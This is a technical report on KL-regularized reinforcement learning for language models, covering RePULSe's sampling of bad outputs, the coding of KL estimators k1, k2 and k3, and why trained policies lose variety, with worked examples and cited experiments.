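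By contrast, when the sampler for a 0.6B model received new parameters only every 64 steps, combining score centering with capped weights worked best. A stale sampler can be far from the policy, so removing the drift is not enough.

These experiments are good evidence that drift can destabilise training, but they used severe mismatches and answers of at most 1,024 tokens, and many of the weaker methods had only one run at 30B. It is less clear how much drift matters in a long run with a small mismatch. The mild 8-bit result suggests that the problem may take more than 800 steps to appear in such a run, if it appears at all.

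### RePULSe: sampling bad outputs on purpose

Policy gradient training seldom samples a bad output once such outputs have become rare. If harmful answers have a total probability of one in 100,000, only about one in 200 batches of 500 samples will contain one. But a model that answers billions of questions would still produce many harmful answers. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RePULSe, a method that trains a second language model to find bad outputs.

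The second model, q, approximates the distribution

σ(x) ∝ π(x)·exp(−κ·r(x)),

where a larger κ > 0 puts more weight on low rewards. Self-normalised importance weights correct for the remaining difference between q and σ. The policy's update has an ordinary part, REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline on its own samples, and an additional part,

−α·E_σ[∇log π(x)],

which lowers the probability of the bad outputs. The number α sets its strength. If the samples came from π, this additional part would average to zero. Its entire effect comes from the difference between σ and π.

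The additional part is also the gradient of −α·log E_π[exp(−κ·r(x))], so it penalises the policy mainly for its worst outputs. This is the risk-seeking objective from control as inference, with the sign of the reward reversed and the objective minimised. Zhao and colleagues show that subtracting a suitable multiple of exp(−κ·r(x)) from each reward would give the same expected update from the policy's own samples. Nearly all of that update would come from the rare batches that contain a bad output, whereas the learned sampler spreads it over every batch.

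#### A higher baseline on the bad samples

Zhao and colleagues first tried ordinary REINFORCE on the samples from σ, with the samples' mean reward r̄ as the baseline. The policy quickly learned to write text that was bad but not the worst. For example, if half the samples have a reward of −9 and half have −5, the mean is −7 and the coefficients are −2 and 2, so the update makes the second half more likely even though they are also bad.

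Raising the baseline to some b > r̄ fixes this. Rearranging the expected update shows why:

E_σ[(r(x) − b)·∇log π(x)] = E_σ[(r(x) − r̄)·∇log π(x)] − (b − r̄)·E_σ[∇log π(x)].

The last term lowers the likelihood of samples from σ, more strongly as b rises. With b = 0, the coefficients in the example are −9 and −5, so the update pushes against both outputs. This is the off-policy baseline identity with σ as the sampler. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept only the likelihood-lowering term, which is simpler. In preliminary tests, using the policy's own average reward as the high baseline worked about as well.

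A zero-mean term also appeared to help in training the sampler q. Zhao and colleagues compared DPG with a version of the contrastive method for learning twists that has the same expected gradient but adds an importance-weighted term with zero mean. This term cancels the update when all outputs in a batch are identical. The two methods performed similarly in a small test, but DPG did worse in a larger one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the added term reduces both variance and committal behaviour, though they did not separate these effects.

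#### The experiments

The small test used DistilGPT2 and the prompt "This man is a", with outputs of at most two tokens. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, and an output counted as bad if it contained any of about 20 tokens, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the probability of a bad output exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

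REINFORCE and PPO reduced this probability quickly at first but made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. Every method used the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made only half as many policy updates.

The larger experiments used SmolLM-135M-Instruct with answers of up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with answers of up to 100. Both models trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them designed to elicit harmful answers, with KL penalties of β = 0.2 and β = 2. An answer counted as bad if its reward fell below −5 for SmolLM or −7 for Llama. The evaluation used 10,000 new prompts and ten training runs per setting for SmolLM, and 2,500 prompts and five runs for Llama.

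With a KL penalty, a policy that produces bad outputs less often than p* must have a lower penalised reward than p*. Where bad outputs were least common, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between penalised reward and the frequency of bad outputs than PPO, REINFORCE with and without transformed rewards, and a version of RePULSe that drew its bad samples from the policy itself. The last comparison is the most informative because it isolates the benefit of the learned sampler.

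RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack with automatically generated prompt suffixes, but this test used only ten prompts. The experiments used the same reward model to train the policy and to identify bad answers, so the results do not show whether people would consider the same answers bad. RePULSe's advantage depended on training long enough. With weaker KL penalties, the policies were further from convergence, and other methods given twice as many policy updates did much better than RePULSe.

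## How the KL penalty is coded and which target it reaches

A zero-mean term can also enter training by accident, through the code for the KL penalty. Training programs usually estimate the penalty from the policy's own samples, and they can use any of several estimates in either of two places. One combination gives the penalty no expected effect, and others pull the policy towards a distribution other than p*.

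### Three estimates of one divergence

Write u(x) = π0(x)/π(x) for an output x sampled from the policy. The three common estimates of KL(π‖π0) are

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½(log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u.

The estimators k1, k2 and k3 come from Schulman's blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), which is about measuring the divergence, a different task from minimising it. k1 is the quantity that KL averages, so it is unbiased, but single values can be negative. k2 is never negative, and its small bias shrinks as the two distributions get closer. k3 adds u − 1 to k1. Because u averages to one under π, the added term has zero mean and acts as a control variate. It also keeps k3 from ever being negative.

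In the three-output example with the policy at p*, the true divergence from the base model is 0.161.

| Estimate | A | B | C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.642 | 0.051 | 0.744 | 0.161 | 0.563 |
| k2 | 0.206 | 0.001 | 0.277 | 0.171 | 0.119 |
| k3 | 0.258 | 0.001 | 0.219 | 0.161 | 0.109 |

Here k1 needs about 26 times as many samples as k3 for the same precision. The k3 estimator is a good choice for tracking how far a policy has drifted.

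### In the reward or in the loss

A program can treat the estimate as a fixed number and subtract β times it from the reward, as PPO implementations usually do. Or it can add β times the estimate to the loss and differentiate it, as in GRPO. For any estimate k, the product rule gives

∇E_π[k] = E_π[k·∇log π] + E_π[∇k].

Putting k in the reward produces only the first term. Putting it in the loss produces only the second, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled outputs as fixed, although θ affects which outputs the policy samples. If k has the right average value, the two terms sum to the right gradient, but either one alone may not equal it.

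For the loss, the derivatives follow from ∇u = −u·∇log π:

- ∇k1 = ∇log π, which averages to zero.
- ∇k2 = log(π/π0)·∇log π, which averages to ∇KL(π‖π0), the correct gradient.
- ∇k3 = (1 − u)·∇log π. The 1 contributes nothing on average, and the rest is −E_π0[∇log π], which is ∇KL(π0‖π).

The result for k2 holds because k2 is the squared log-ratio loss with π0 as the target. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also classifies k1 as having the right value and the wrong gradient, k2 as having the wrong value and the right gradient, and k3 as having the right value but the gradient of the opposite KL.

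| Estimate | Expected gradient in the reward | Expected gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | ∇KL(π‖π0) | 0 |
| k2 | Generally neither KL's gradient | ∇KL(π‖π0) |
| k3 | ∇KL(π‖π0) − ∇KL(π0‖π) | ∇KL(π0‖π) |

Adding β·k1 to the loss lowers every sample's coefficient by β, which is the same as raising the baseline by β, so it adds no KL penalty. If a developer sets β = 1 to get a strong penalty, with rewards of zero or one and the leave-one-out mean as the baseline, no coefficient is ever positive, and even a correct answer can become less likely when the policy samples it.

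k3 in the reward has a worse problem. If the policy produces an output much less often than the base model does, u is large, so k3 is large, and subtracting it makes the output rarer still. For whole outputs, the update follows the gradient of E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) + β·KL(π0‖π). This has no maximum, because the last term grows without limit as the probability of any base-model output goes to zero. k1 is negative for such an output, so subtracting it raises the reward and helps the output recover.

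Tang and Munos point out that the effect of k3 in the loss is accidental. The estimate k1 + c·(u − 1) has the right average for every constant c, but differentiating it gives c·∇KL(π0‖π) on average. A constant that Schulman introduced to reduce the variance of a measurement therefore sets the strength of the penalty, and c = 0 gives no penalty. Tang and Munos found such losses in the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

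### The optimum under k3

Training with k3 in the loss maximises E_π[r] − β·KL(π0‖π), at least when the model treats an output as a single choice. At the maximum, raising the probability of any output must have the same marginal benefit λ:

r(x) + β·π0(x)/π(x) = λ, so π(x) = π0(x)·β/(λ − r(x)).

The number λ must exceed the highest reward, and a binary search finds the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. Multiplying the first equation by π(x) and summing over outputs shows that λ is the policy's average reward plus β.

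In the three-output example, λ ≈ 1.821 when β = 1. The table also gives results for β = 0.1 with the same rewards.

| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| p*, β = 1 | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 |
| k3 optimum, β = 1 | 0.275 | 0.266 | 0.460 |
| p*, β = 0.1 | 0.000002 | 0.0015 | 0.9985 |
| k3 optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.0355 | 0.0420 | 0.9225 |

At β = 1 the two optima are close, and J at the k3 optimum is only 0.006 below its maximum. But the k3 optimum lowers the probability of output B, while the other optimum raises it. Under k3 an output gains probability only if its reward exceeds the policy's average reward, which is 0.821 here, and B's reward is 0.693.

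As β shrinks, the probability of a bad output falls exponentially in 1/β under p*, but only roughly in proportion to β under k3. At β = 0.1, A has a probability of 3.6% under k3, compared with two in a million under p*.

Tang and Munos checked this on bandits with 100 arms and normally distributed random rewards, using four samples per update and 100 repetitions. With k3 in the loss, the policy did not approach p*. Larger samples brought the policy closer to the k3 optimum, but its distance from p* levelled off.

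Tang and Munos also trained on the penalty alone, starting the policy away from π0. The correct gradient steadily reduced KL(π‖π0), differentiating k3 reduced it more slowly, and differentiating k1 increased it. The expected update from differentiating k1 is zero, so they attribute the increase to random drift in the parameters, the same kind of movement that a constant coefficient causes with two outputs and no reward signal.

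### Penalties summed over tokens

A language model's loss usually contains one KL estimate per token, and the program differentiates each estimate with the preceding text held fixed. Even with k2, this gives only part of the sequence-level gradient, because each token's term omits the later log-ratios.

This omission also changes the optimum. Suppose β = 1 and the base model is equally likely to start with "a" or "b". After "a" the reward is always 1.43. After "b" there are two equally likely endings, with rewards 0 and 2. The average of exp(r) is about 4.19 in both cases, so p* keeps the two starts equally likely. After "b", the policy picks the better ending 88% of the time, which adds a KL of 0.33. A token-level k2 loss leaves that KL out of the first token's gradient. If each token has its own logit after each prefix, training therefore converges to a policy that starts with "b" 58% of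 the time. Subtracting the summed k1 from the reward avoids the error.

Token-level k3 matches KL(π0‖π) for whole texts even less well, because the gradient of that KL averages over prefixes written by the base model, while the sampled prefixes come from the policy. Tang and Munos conclude that the sum over tokens is not even a partial gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence. If the policy has separate logits after every prefix, the formula for the k3 optimum still applies to each token, with r(x) replaced by the average reward after adding that token.

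### Language-model experiments

Tang and Munos trained an 8B Llama 3 model on 7,500 MATH problems with a reward for matching the reference answer. k1 in the loss gave the least reward for a given divergence from the base model, whatever the value of β. But the correct gradient and k3 traced out similar curves of reward against divergence. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the base model for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal. (At p* in the three-output example, they are 0.161 and 0.157.)

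They then trained an 8B model on its own samples to imitate a 70B model, so the two distributions started far apart. The token-level k2 gradient reduced KL(π‖π0), where π0 is the 70B model, while k3 made little progress. The full sequence-level gradient did better than either. Subtracting a leave-one-out baseline, or dropping the log-ratios of earlier tokens, sped up training further.

The broadest comparison is in *A Comedy of Estimators* by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with fresh samples, a leave-one-out baseline and five answers per problem, and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. In further runs with asynchronous generation, where the samples came from older policies, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH.

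| Penalty | Fresh samples | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Often unstable | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Unstable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable | Stable |
| None | Used as the reference | Unstable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1; the paper's text and figure caption give conflicting results for the two values in between. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as training with no penalty, as expected when the penalty's expected gradient is zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that added variance caused the instability. The change in sign also matters, since a β of 1 removes every positive coefficient. In the asynchronous runs, β was only 0.005 and training without a penalty also failed, so those runs probably failed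 mainly because they lacked a working penalty.

Training was stable with both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave better final models. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and, to test performance outside the training distribution, on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement over k3 in the loss was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on science. For Llama, it was 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on science. In these tests, the advantage was not consistently larger outside the training distribution.

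Another of their tests supports the explanation by gradients. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss adds the two halves of the product rule:

(u − 1 − log u)·∇log π + (1 − u)·∇log π = −log u·∇log π.

For a whole output, this gives exactly the same update as k1 in the reward. At β = 0.1 with Qwen, the combination trained well and had the best results on the science questions, although training had collapsed with k3 in the reward alone. k1 in the reward was best on mathematics. Every version with an unbiased gradient beat k3 in the loss.

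Putting k1 in the reward can still fail with some algorithms. Yao and colleagues report that training collapsed with GRPO for all three Qwen3 models they tried. They attribute the collapse to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which distorts the objective when the reward includes the penalty. The distortion is most severe when every answer in a group is correct or every answer is wrong. The rewards then differ only through their log-ratios, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, so a tiny penalty has as much influence as a huge one. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by using algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation.

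### Older samples and the combined estimator

GRPO has a further problem when it reuses samples. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that the reward term is weighted by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the old policy's, but the k3 penalty is not. The penalty therefore averages over the old policy's distribution when it should average over the current policy's.

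Suppose a token has probability 0.2 under the base model, 0.01 under the old policy that generated the batch, and 0.001 under the current policy. Then u = 200, and each time the token appears, the penalty pushes its probability up with a coefficient of 199β. The token appears once in 100 draws in the old batch but would appear only once in 1,000 in fresh samples, so the expected push is ten times too strong. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the same failure, in which tokens that have become much rarer than in the base model get disproportionately large weights, and the noisy updates accumulate and destabilise training.

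The correction in both papers multiplies k3 by the probability ratio ρ. If the program differentiates through ρ as well, the two halves of the product rule combine again:

∇(ρ·k3) = ρ·log(π/π0)·∇log π.

This correction fixes both the sampling error and the direction of the KL. In the example, it changes the coefficient on each draw of the token from 199β to about 0.53β. ρ must stay in the calculation even on fresh samples, where it equals one but its gradient is not zero. With token-level ratios, the correction still omits the effect on later tokens.

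Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with objectives derived in this way. Their best method ended at 44.6% and 41.3% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems, compared with 40.6% and 35.1% for DAPO and 34.6% and 29.0% for GRPO. However, a second implementation of the same corrected objective scored 39.9% and 34.4%, slightly below DAPO. Their methods also differed from GRPO in clipping and problem selection, and they periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. The experiment therefore shows that the corrected objectives work well, but it does not isolate the benefit of including the missing weight.

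For fresh samples there is a simpler repair. Yao and colleagues describe an estimator in the training library verl, called k3+, that has k3's value and k2's gradient:

k3+ = k2 − sg(k2) + sg(k3),

where sg marks a quantity that the program treats as a constant when differentiating. The two copies of k2 cancel in value, which leaves k3, while only the first k2 contributes a gradient. A developer can then log an accurate divergence and train on the correct token-level gradient.

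Using plain k2 also avoids the exponential in k3, which matters when the log-ratio is computed over a whole text. If the base model's log-probability is 10 higher than the policy's, k2 is 50 and k3 is about 22,000. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 for this reason, and only k2 made learning stable in its comparison of the three estimates on Sudoku puzzles.

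### Is a biased penalty good enough?

There is a reasonable defence of putting k3 in the loss. Many successful models have trained this way, it still pulls the policy towards π0, and near π0 the two directions of KL agree to second order. Shah and colleagues found it stable even with old samples. Yao and colleagues also found support for it with Qwen3-4B, where the ordinary token-level loss had a higher pass@16 than their corrected version on AIME 2024 (46.5% against 41.1%) and AIME 2025 (50.9% against 42.2%). With the 30B model, the corrected version was well ahead on both AIME 2024 (63.9% against 51.3%) and AIME 2025 (45.2% against 22.0%).

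The defence is stronger when rewards are zero or one, because both p* and the k3 optimum then multiply the probability of every correct answer by one factor and of every wrong answer by another. For a single prompt, the two penalties therefore lead to the same family of policies, and β only determines which one is reached. If the base model is right 30% of the time and β = 0.1, p* is right 99.99% of the time and the k3 optimum 93.2%. Lowering β to about 0.00015 for the k3 penalty would give the same policy as p* at β = 0.1. This may partly explain why Tang and Munos saw similar curves, since they compared the methods at equal divergence.

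It also makes the results of Shah and colleagues harder to interpret, because they compared methods at equal β. In their runs a lower β generally gave better performance, so k3 may have done worse partly because it held the policy closer to the base model. Consistent with this, KL(π0‖π) stayed lower and entropy stayed higher with k3 in the loss, though they say these measurements do not explain the gap in performance. A comparison with β tuned separately for each penalty would be more informative.

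The defence is weaker when rewards take many values, because in general no β then makes the two optima equal. It fails when the policy starts far from its reference, as in the imitation experiment. It also does not extend to k1 in the loss, which has no expected effect on fresh samples at any β, or to k3 in the reward, which drives rare outputs further from the base model. Using k3 in the loss may often do little harm in practice, but β no longer means what it does in p*, and a policy trained to convergence should not be expected to match p*.

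## Which outputs each method keeps when the fit is imperfect

With a correctly coded penalty, the policy gradient, DPG and the squared log-ratio loss all have the target p* as their optimum. They reach it only if the model can represent p* and training runs to convergence. Otherwise, they end at different policies, which differ most on good outputs that the base model rarely writes.

### When the model cannot represent the target

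Suppose an output consists of two letters, each a or b, and the reward is 1 if the letters match and 0 otherwise. The base model writes all four strings equally often. With β ≈ 0.218, exp(1/β) is 99, so p* gives aa and bb a probability of 49.5% each. If the policy must choose the two letters independently, it can represent the base model but not p*, because under p* the second letter depends on the first.

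| Distribution | aa | bb | ab or ba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target p* | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| Best fit by forward KL | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Best fit by reverse KL | 97.8% | 0.01% | 2.2% |

The forward-KL fit matches the target's letter frequencies. The target uses each letter half the time, so the fit is the same as the base model. It produces both good strings, but half of its outputs are bad. The reverse-KL fit almost always writes aa and almost never writes bb. Its reverse KL is 0.68, compared with 1.61 for the forward-KL fit. Swapping the two letters gives an equally good fit that almost always writes bb.

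In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman works through a larger example exactly. Each output is a string of three letters from a three-letter alphabet, and it is correct if its first and last letters match. The base model is correct about 35% of the time. The policy can base each letter only on the one before it, so the third letter cannot depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, maximising J put 97% of the policy's probability on aaa, bbb and ccc. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on aaa alone. The best forward-KL fit kept far more variety but was correct only 39% of the time, slightly more often than the base model. As Dymetman argues, the collapsed policy approximates the target less well, but it is the better choice for someone who only needs a correct string.

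Rearranging the identity for J shows why a small β has this effect:

KL(π‖p*) = log Z − E_π[r]/β + KL(π‖π0).

Lowering β gives differences in reward more weight in the reverse KL to p*, relative to differences in KL from the base model. Suppose one policy repeats a single answer and is right 99.9% of the time, while another writes varied answers and is right 99% of the time. If the first policy's KL from the base model is larger by 5, its reverse KL to p* is still lower once β is below 0.0018.

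Dymetman argues that language models are in this position because they can easily memorise one answer by making each successive token likely. Matching p* is harder because the model needs the right probabilities at every point where correct answers diverge. For some simple combinations of base model and correctness check, no model of the same type can match the target. Dymetman presents the resulting collapse as a qualitative prediction and does not claim to have proved it for real models.

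### Correct outputs in their original proportions

For rewards of zero or one, p* has a natural limit as β goes to zero. Let P0 be the base model's probability of a correct output. The limit is the filtered model,

p_F(x) = π0(x)/P0 if x is correct, and 0 otherwise.

Rejection sampling from the base model gives exact samples from p_F. Among all distributions that produce only correct outputs, p_F has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. That divergence is −log P0, or about 2.3 nats if the base model is right 10% of the time.

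The reverse KL, KL(π‖p_F), can't be used to train an ordinary language model directly towards p_F because it is infinite for every such policy. The model gives every token some probability, so it gives every wrong output some probability too. The reverse KL contains log(π(x)/p_F(x)), which is infinite for these outputs because p_F(x) is zero. The reverse KL is infinite even for p* at any positive β, although p* gets arbitrarily close to p_F in total variation distance. The forward KL, KL(p_F‖π), averages only over correct outputs and can be finite.

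Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use a family of divergences that runs between the two KL directions. For α between 0 and 1, the α-divergence is

D_α(π, p_F) = (1 − Σ_x π(x)^α·p_F(x)^(1−α))/(α(1−α)).

It approaches the forward KL as α goes to 0 and the reverse KL as α goes to 1. In between, it is finite even when the policy sometimes writes wrong outputs. The coefficient in a descent step is

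((p_F(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1)/(1−α).

At α = 0, this is DPG's coefficient with a baseline of one. As α rises, the coefficient depends less on how rare a correct output has become under the policy. If a correct output is 100 times as likely under p_F as under the policy, the power in the formula is 100 at α = 0, 10 at α = 0.5 and about 1.6 at α = 0.9. When α is very close to 1, the power is about 1 for every correct output and 0 for every wrong one, so the update becomes an ordinary policy gradient on the reward, without a KL penalty.

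Kruszewski and colleagues also split the divergence into two parts. Let P be the policy's probability of a correct output and π_c its distribution over correct outputs alone. Then

D_α(π, p_F) = (1 − P^α)/(α(1−α)) + P^α·D_α(π_c, p_F).

The first part penalises wrong outputs, and the second penalises wrong proportions among correct ones. As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit while the second normally stays finite, so accuracy increasingly outweighs variety.

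In the two-letter example, p_F gives aa and bb probability 1/2 each. The best fit is the base model for α below 1/2 and a single repeated string for α above 1/2. The solution jumps between these extremes because this policy allows so few compromises between them. A larger model can presumably trade accuracy for variety more gradually.

### Tests on formal proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They trained the 7B model DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on about 10,000 problems and held out 200 for testing. The table gives accuracy on one attempt, the chance of at least one correct proof in 256 attempts, and the entropy of the tactics (proof commands), which is higher when the proofs are more varied.

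| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Tactic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 |
| RLOO, no KL penalty | 70.5% | 81.5% | 1.61 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 2.67 |
| Reward for pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% | 2.84 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 2.64 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 2.65 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 2.34 |
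| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 |

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence causes the loss of variety and that the filtered target is sound. The best evidence is the α-DPG rows, which share a target and an algorithm. Yet as α rises from 0.25 to 0.999, pass@256 falls from 88.5% to 81.5%, while single-attempt accuracy improves by almost ten points.

The comparison with GRPO is weaker evidence because the GRPO and RLOO runs that lost coverage had no KL penalty, so they did not target p*. With a penalty of β = 0.1, GRPO solved only three fewer test problems in 256 attempts than the best α-DPG model, and one more than the untrained model. Restoring the penalty recovered most of the lost coverage without α-divergences.

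The version with α = 0 is also only an approximate forward-KL method, because Kruszewski and colleagues capped the coefficients at 10 after large ones made training unstable at low α. A correct proof that is 400 times as likely under p_F as under the policy therefore gets a coefficient of 10 instead of 399. They say they cannot tell whether α changes the best policy the model can represent or only the path training takes, and they suggest raising α gradually during training to find out.

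*Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes the drop in variety to reverse KL and adds a second loss to GRPO. For each group of sampled answers, this loss compares a softmax of the rewards with a softmax of the policy's average log-probability per token. The method raised solution quality on NP-Bench, a set of hard combinatorial problems, from 40.1% to 43.9% of a reference standard.

This loss is a squared error over answers sampled from the policy, although the paper describes it as an approximation of the forward KL. A good answer that the policy never samples cannot affect the loss. Averaging over tokens also changes the target, as dividing by length does in FlowRL. The results support adding the loss to GRPO, but they provide little evidence about the direction of the KL.

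### The argument that the target lacks variety

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues examine the target p* instead of the fit. A flexible enough model reaches the same p* with either KL direction, so the first check should be whether p* itself is varied. They call a target multimodal if it gives every high-reward output a high probability, and argue that common settings rarely produce such a target.

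The argument uses the ratio between two outputs' probabilities, in which Z cancels:

log(p*(x)/p*(y)) = log(π0(x)/π0(y)) + (r(x) − r(y))/β.

When the base model writes two outputs equally often and β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better output about 10^43 times as likely as the other in the target distribution. Equally rewarded outputs keep their base-model ratio at every β, so a correct answer that was 15 times rarer than another with the same reward stays 15 times rarer when the penalty is weakened.

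Two outputs that differ in both base probability and reward may be equally likely at one value of β. In one example, the first output has reward 0.75 and a base log-probability of −4.05, and the second has reward 1 and a base log-probability of −5.95. They are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. The first output is more likely above this value, and the second is more likely below it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that the optimum gives every output a probability above zero. This doesn't contradict the point above, because an output with a probability of 10^−43 meets that condition but would never appear in practice.

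The two sides also judge variety by different standards. Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep the base model's proportions among correct answers, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues want all good answers to be common, so they would count some filtered models as collapsed.

### Which explanation fits the evidence

The argument about the target is convincing for graded rewards and a small β. If p* puts almost all of its probability on one output, fitting p* more closely cannot restore variety.

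For rewards of zero or one, however, the target p* cannot explain why a trained model's pass@k falls below the base model's. p* is right more often than the base model on any question that the base model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If the base model is right 1% of the time and β = 0.1, p* is right 99.5% of the time. A policy that matched p* would therefore have a higher pass@k than the base model on these questions at every k. In the Lean runs without a penalty, trained models solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the untrained model did. Possible causes include the missing penalty, the limits of the model, the path of training and poor generalisation to new problems.

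Stopping early can also reduce variety, even with exact gradients. When a policy writes one correct answer 40% of the time and another 10%, the plain policy gradient favours the more common one. If that policy is the base model, the forward-KL gradient towards p_F starts in the same direction. With one logit per answer and a learning rate of 1, the first forward-KL step raises the ratio of the two correct answers' probabilities from 4 to 5.4. Later forward-KL steps bring the ratio back to 4, whereas the policy gradient without a penalty keeps increasing it.

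Dymetman found a more severe case of dependence on the training path. In the three-letter example, gradient ascent from the base model collapsed at small β even when the policy could represent the target exactly. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β avoided much of the collapse. These calculations used exact gradients, so they leave out the further loss of variety that sampling noise can cause.

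An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues also suggests that the target is only part of the explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with equal rewards, using several values of β and several random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured, but some settled on 2. The target cannot account for the runs that settled on 2, because with equal rewards p* never makes the base model's less likely answer the more likely one, but committal updates could.

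### Changing the reward to change the target

GX-Chen and colleagues respond by designing a more varied target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), treats every output above a reward threshold as good. In each batch it takes the good output z that the base model finds most likely, and replaces the reward of every other good output x with

r(z) + β·(log π0(z) − log π0(x)).

This offsets the base model's preference for z, so the new target gives all good outputs the same probability. Outputs below the threshold keep their rewards.

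In the report's three-output example with β = 1, suppose B and C count as good. B is the anchor because the base model writes it more often. C's reward falls from 1.386 to 1.099, and the target becomes about (0.294, 0.353, 0.353). B and C are now equally likely, even though C was better.

In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced the two answers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests. The base model averaged 4.01 distinct answers, compared with 3.88 after RLOO, 4.14 after MARA and 4.62 after MARA with a forward-KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the last result is clearly higher than RLOO's. MARA did not improve on RLOO by a measure based on meaning, but it scored higher on a separate reward model. In a drug-design test, MARA found about 4% more distinct high-reward molecules than the standard method at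 the lower of two reward thresholds.

A uniform target could cause problems for long texts. A proof may have a few natural wordings and millions of clumsy ones that a checker would also accept. Giving them all equal probability would make nearly every proof clumsy. In practice, MARA changes rewards only for outputs the policy has already sampled, which probably reduces this problem.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to expected reward itself and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of that outcome. An implementation must treat this divisor, like DPG's weight, as a constant when differentiating. The update then follows the forward-KL gradient towards a distribution proportional to the reward. For rewards of zero or one, that distribution is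 uniform over correct outcomes, the same target MARA would give if wrong outputs had no probability.

### Forward KL as a penalty

Some methods described as forward KL maximise reward minus a multiple of KL(π0‖π), the forward KL from the base model, rather than fitting p* or p_F. This penalty discourages the policy from dropping anything the base model writes, including its mistakes. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the gradient of the combined objective is not a forward-KL gradient towards any fixed target. The objective's optimum is the k3 optimum, where equally rewarded outputs again keep their base-model proportions.

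*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPH-RL, which uses such a penalty as rehearsal. Before training, DPH-RL finds questions that the base model already answers well, such as those it gets right in at least six of eight attempts. It stores the base model's correct answers and trains the policy to keep them likely. On the remaining questions, it trains for reward with no penalty. Because the stored answers are correct samples from the base model, the forward-KL version in effect fits p_F on the easy questions.

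They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Bird dataset to write database queries, then tested it on Bird, on another query dataset, Spider, and on mathematics. The last column shows pass@k averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
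| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric alternative to KL. The direction of the KL made almost no difference to coverage on Bird, but the forward-KL version did much better on the other tests, so its main benefit here was preserving skills that the new training did not exercise.

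The source of the samples may matter as much as the direction of the KL. The k3 estimate in the loss also has the expected gradient of KL(π0‖π) for whole outputs, but it uses the policy's own samples. Once the policy has almost stopped producing an answer, a batch is unlikely to contain it. DPH-RL can keep training on the answer because it was stored beforehand.

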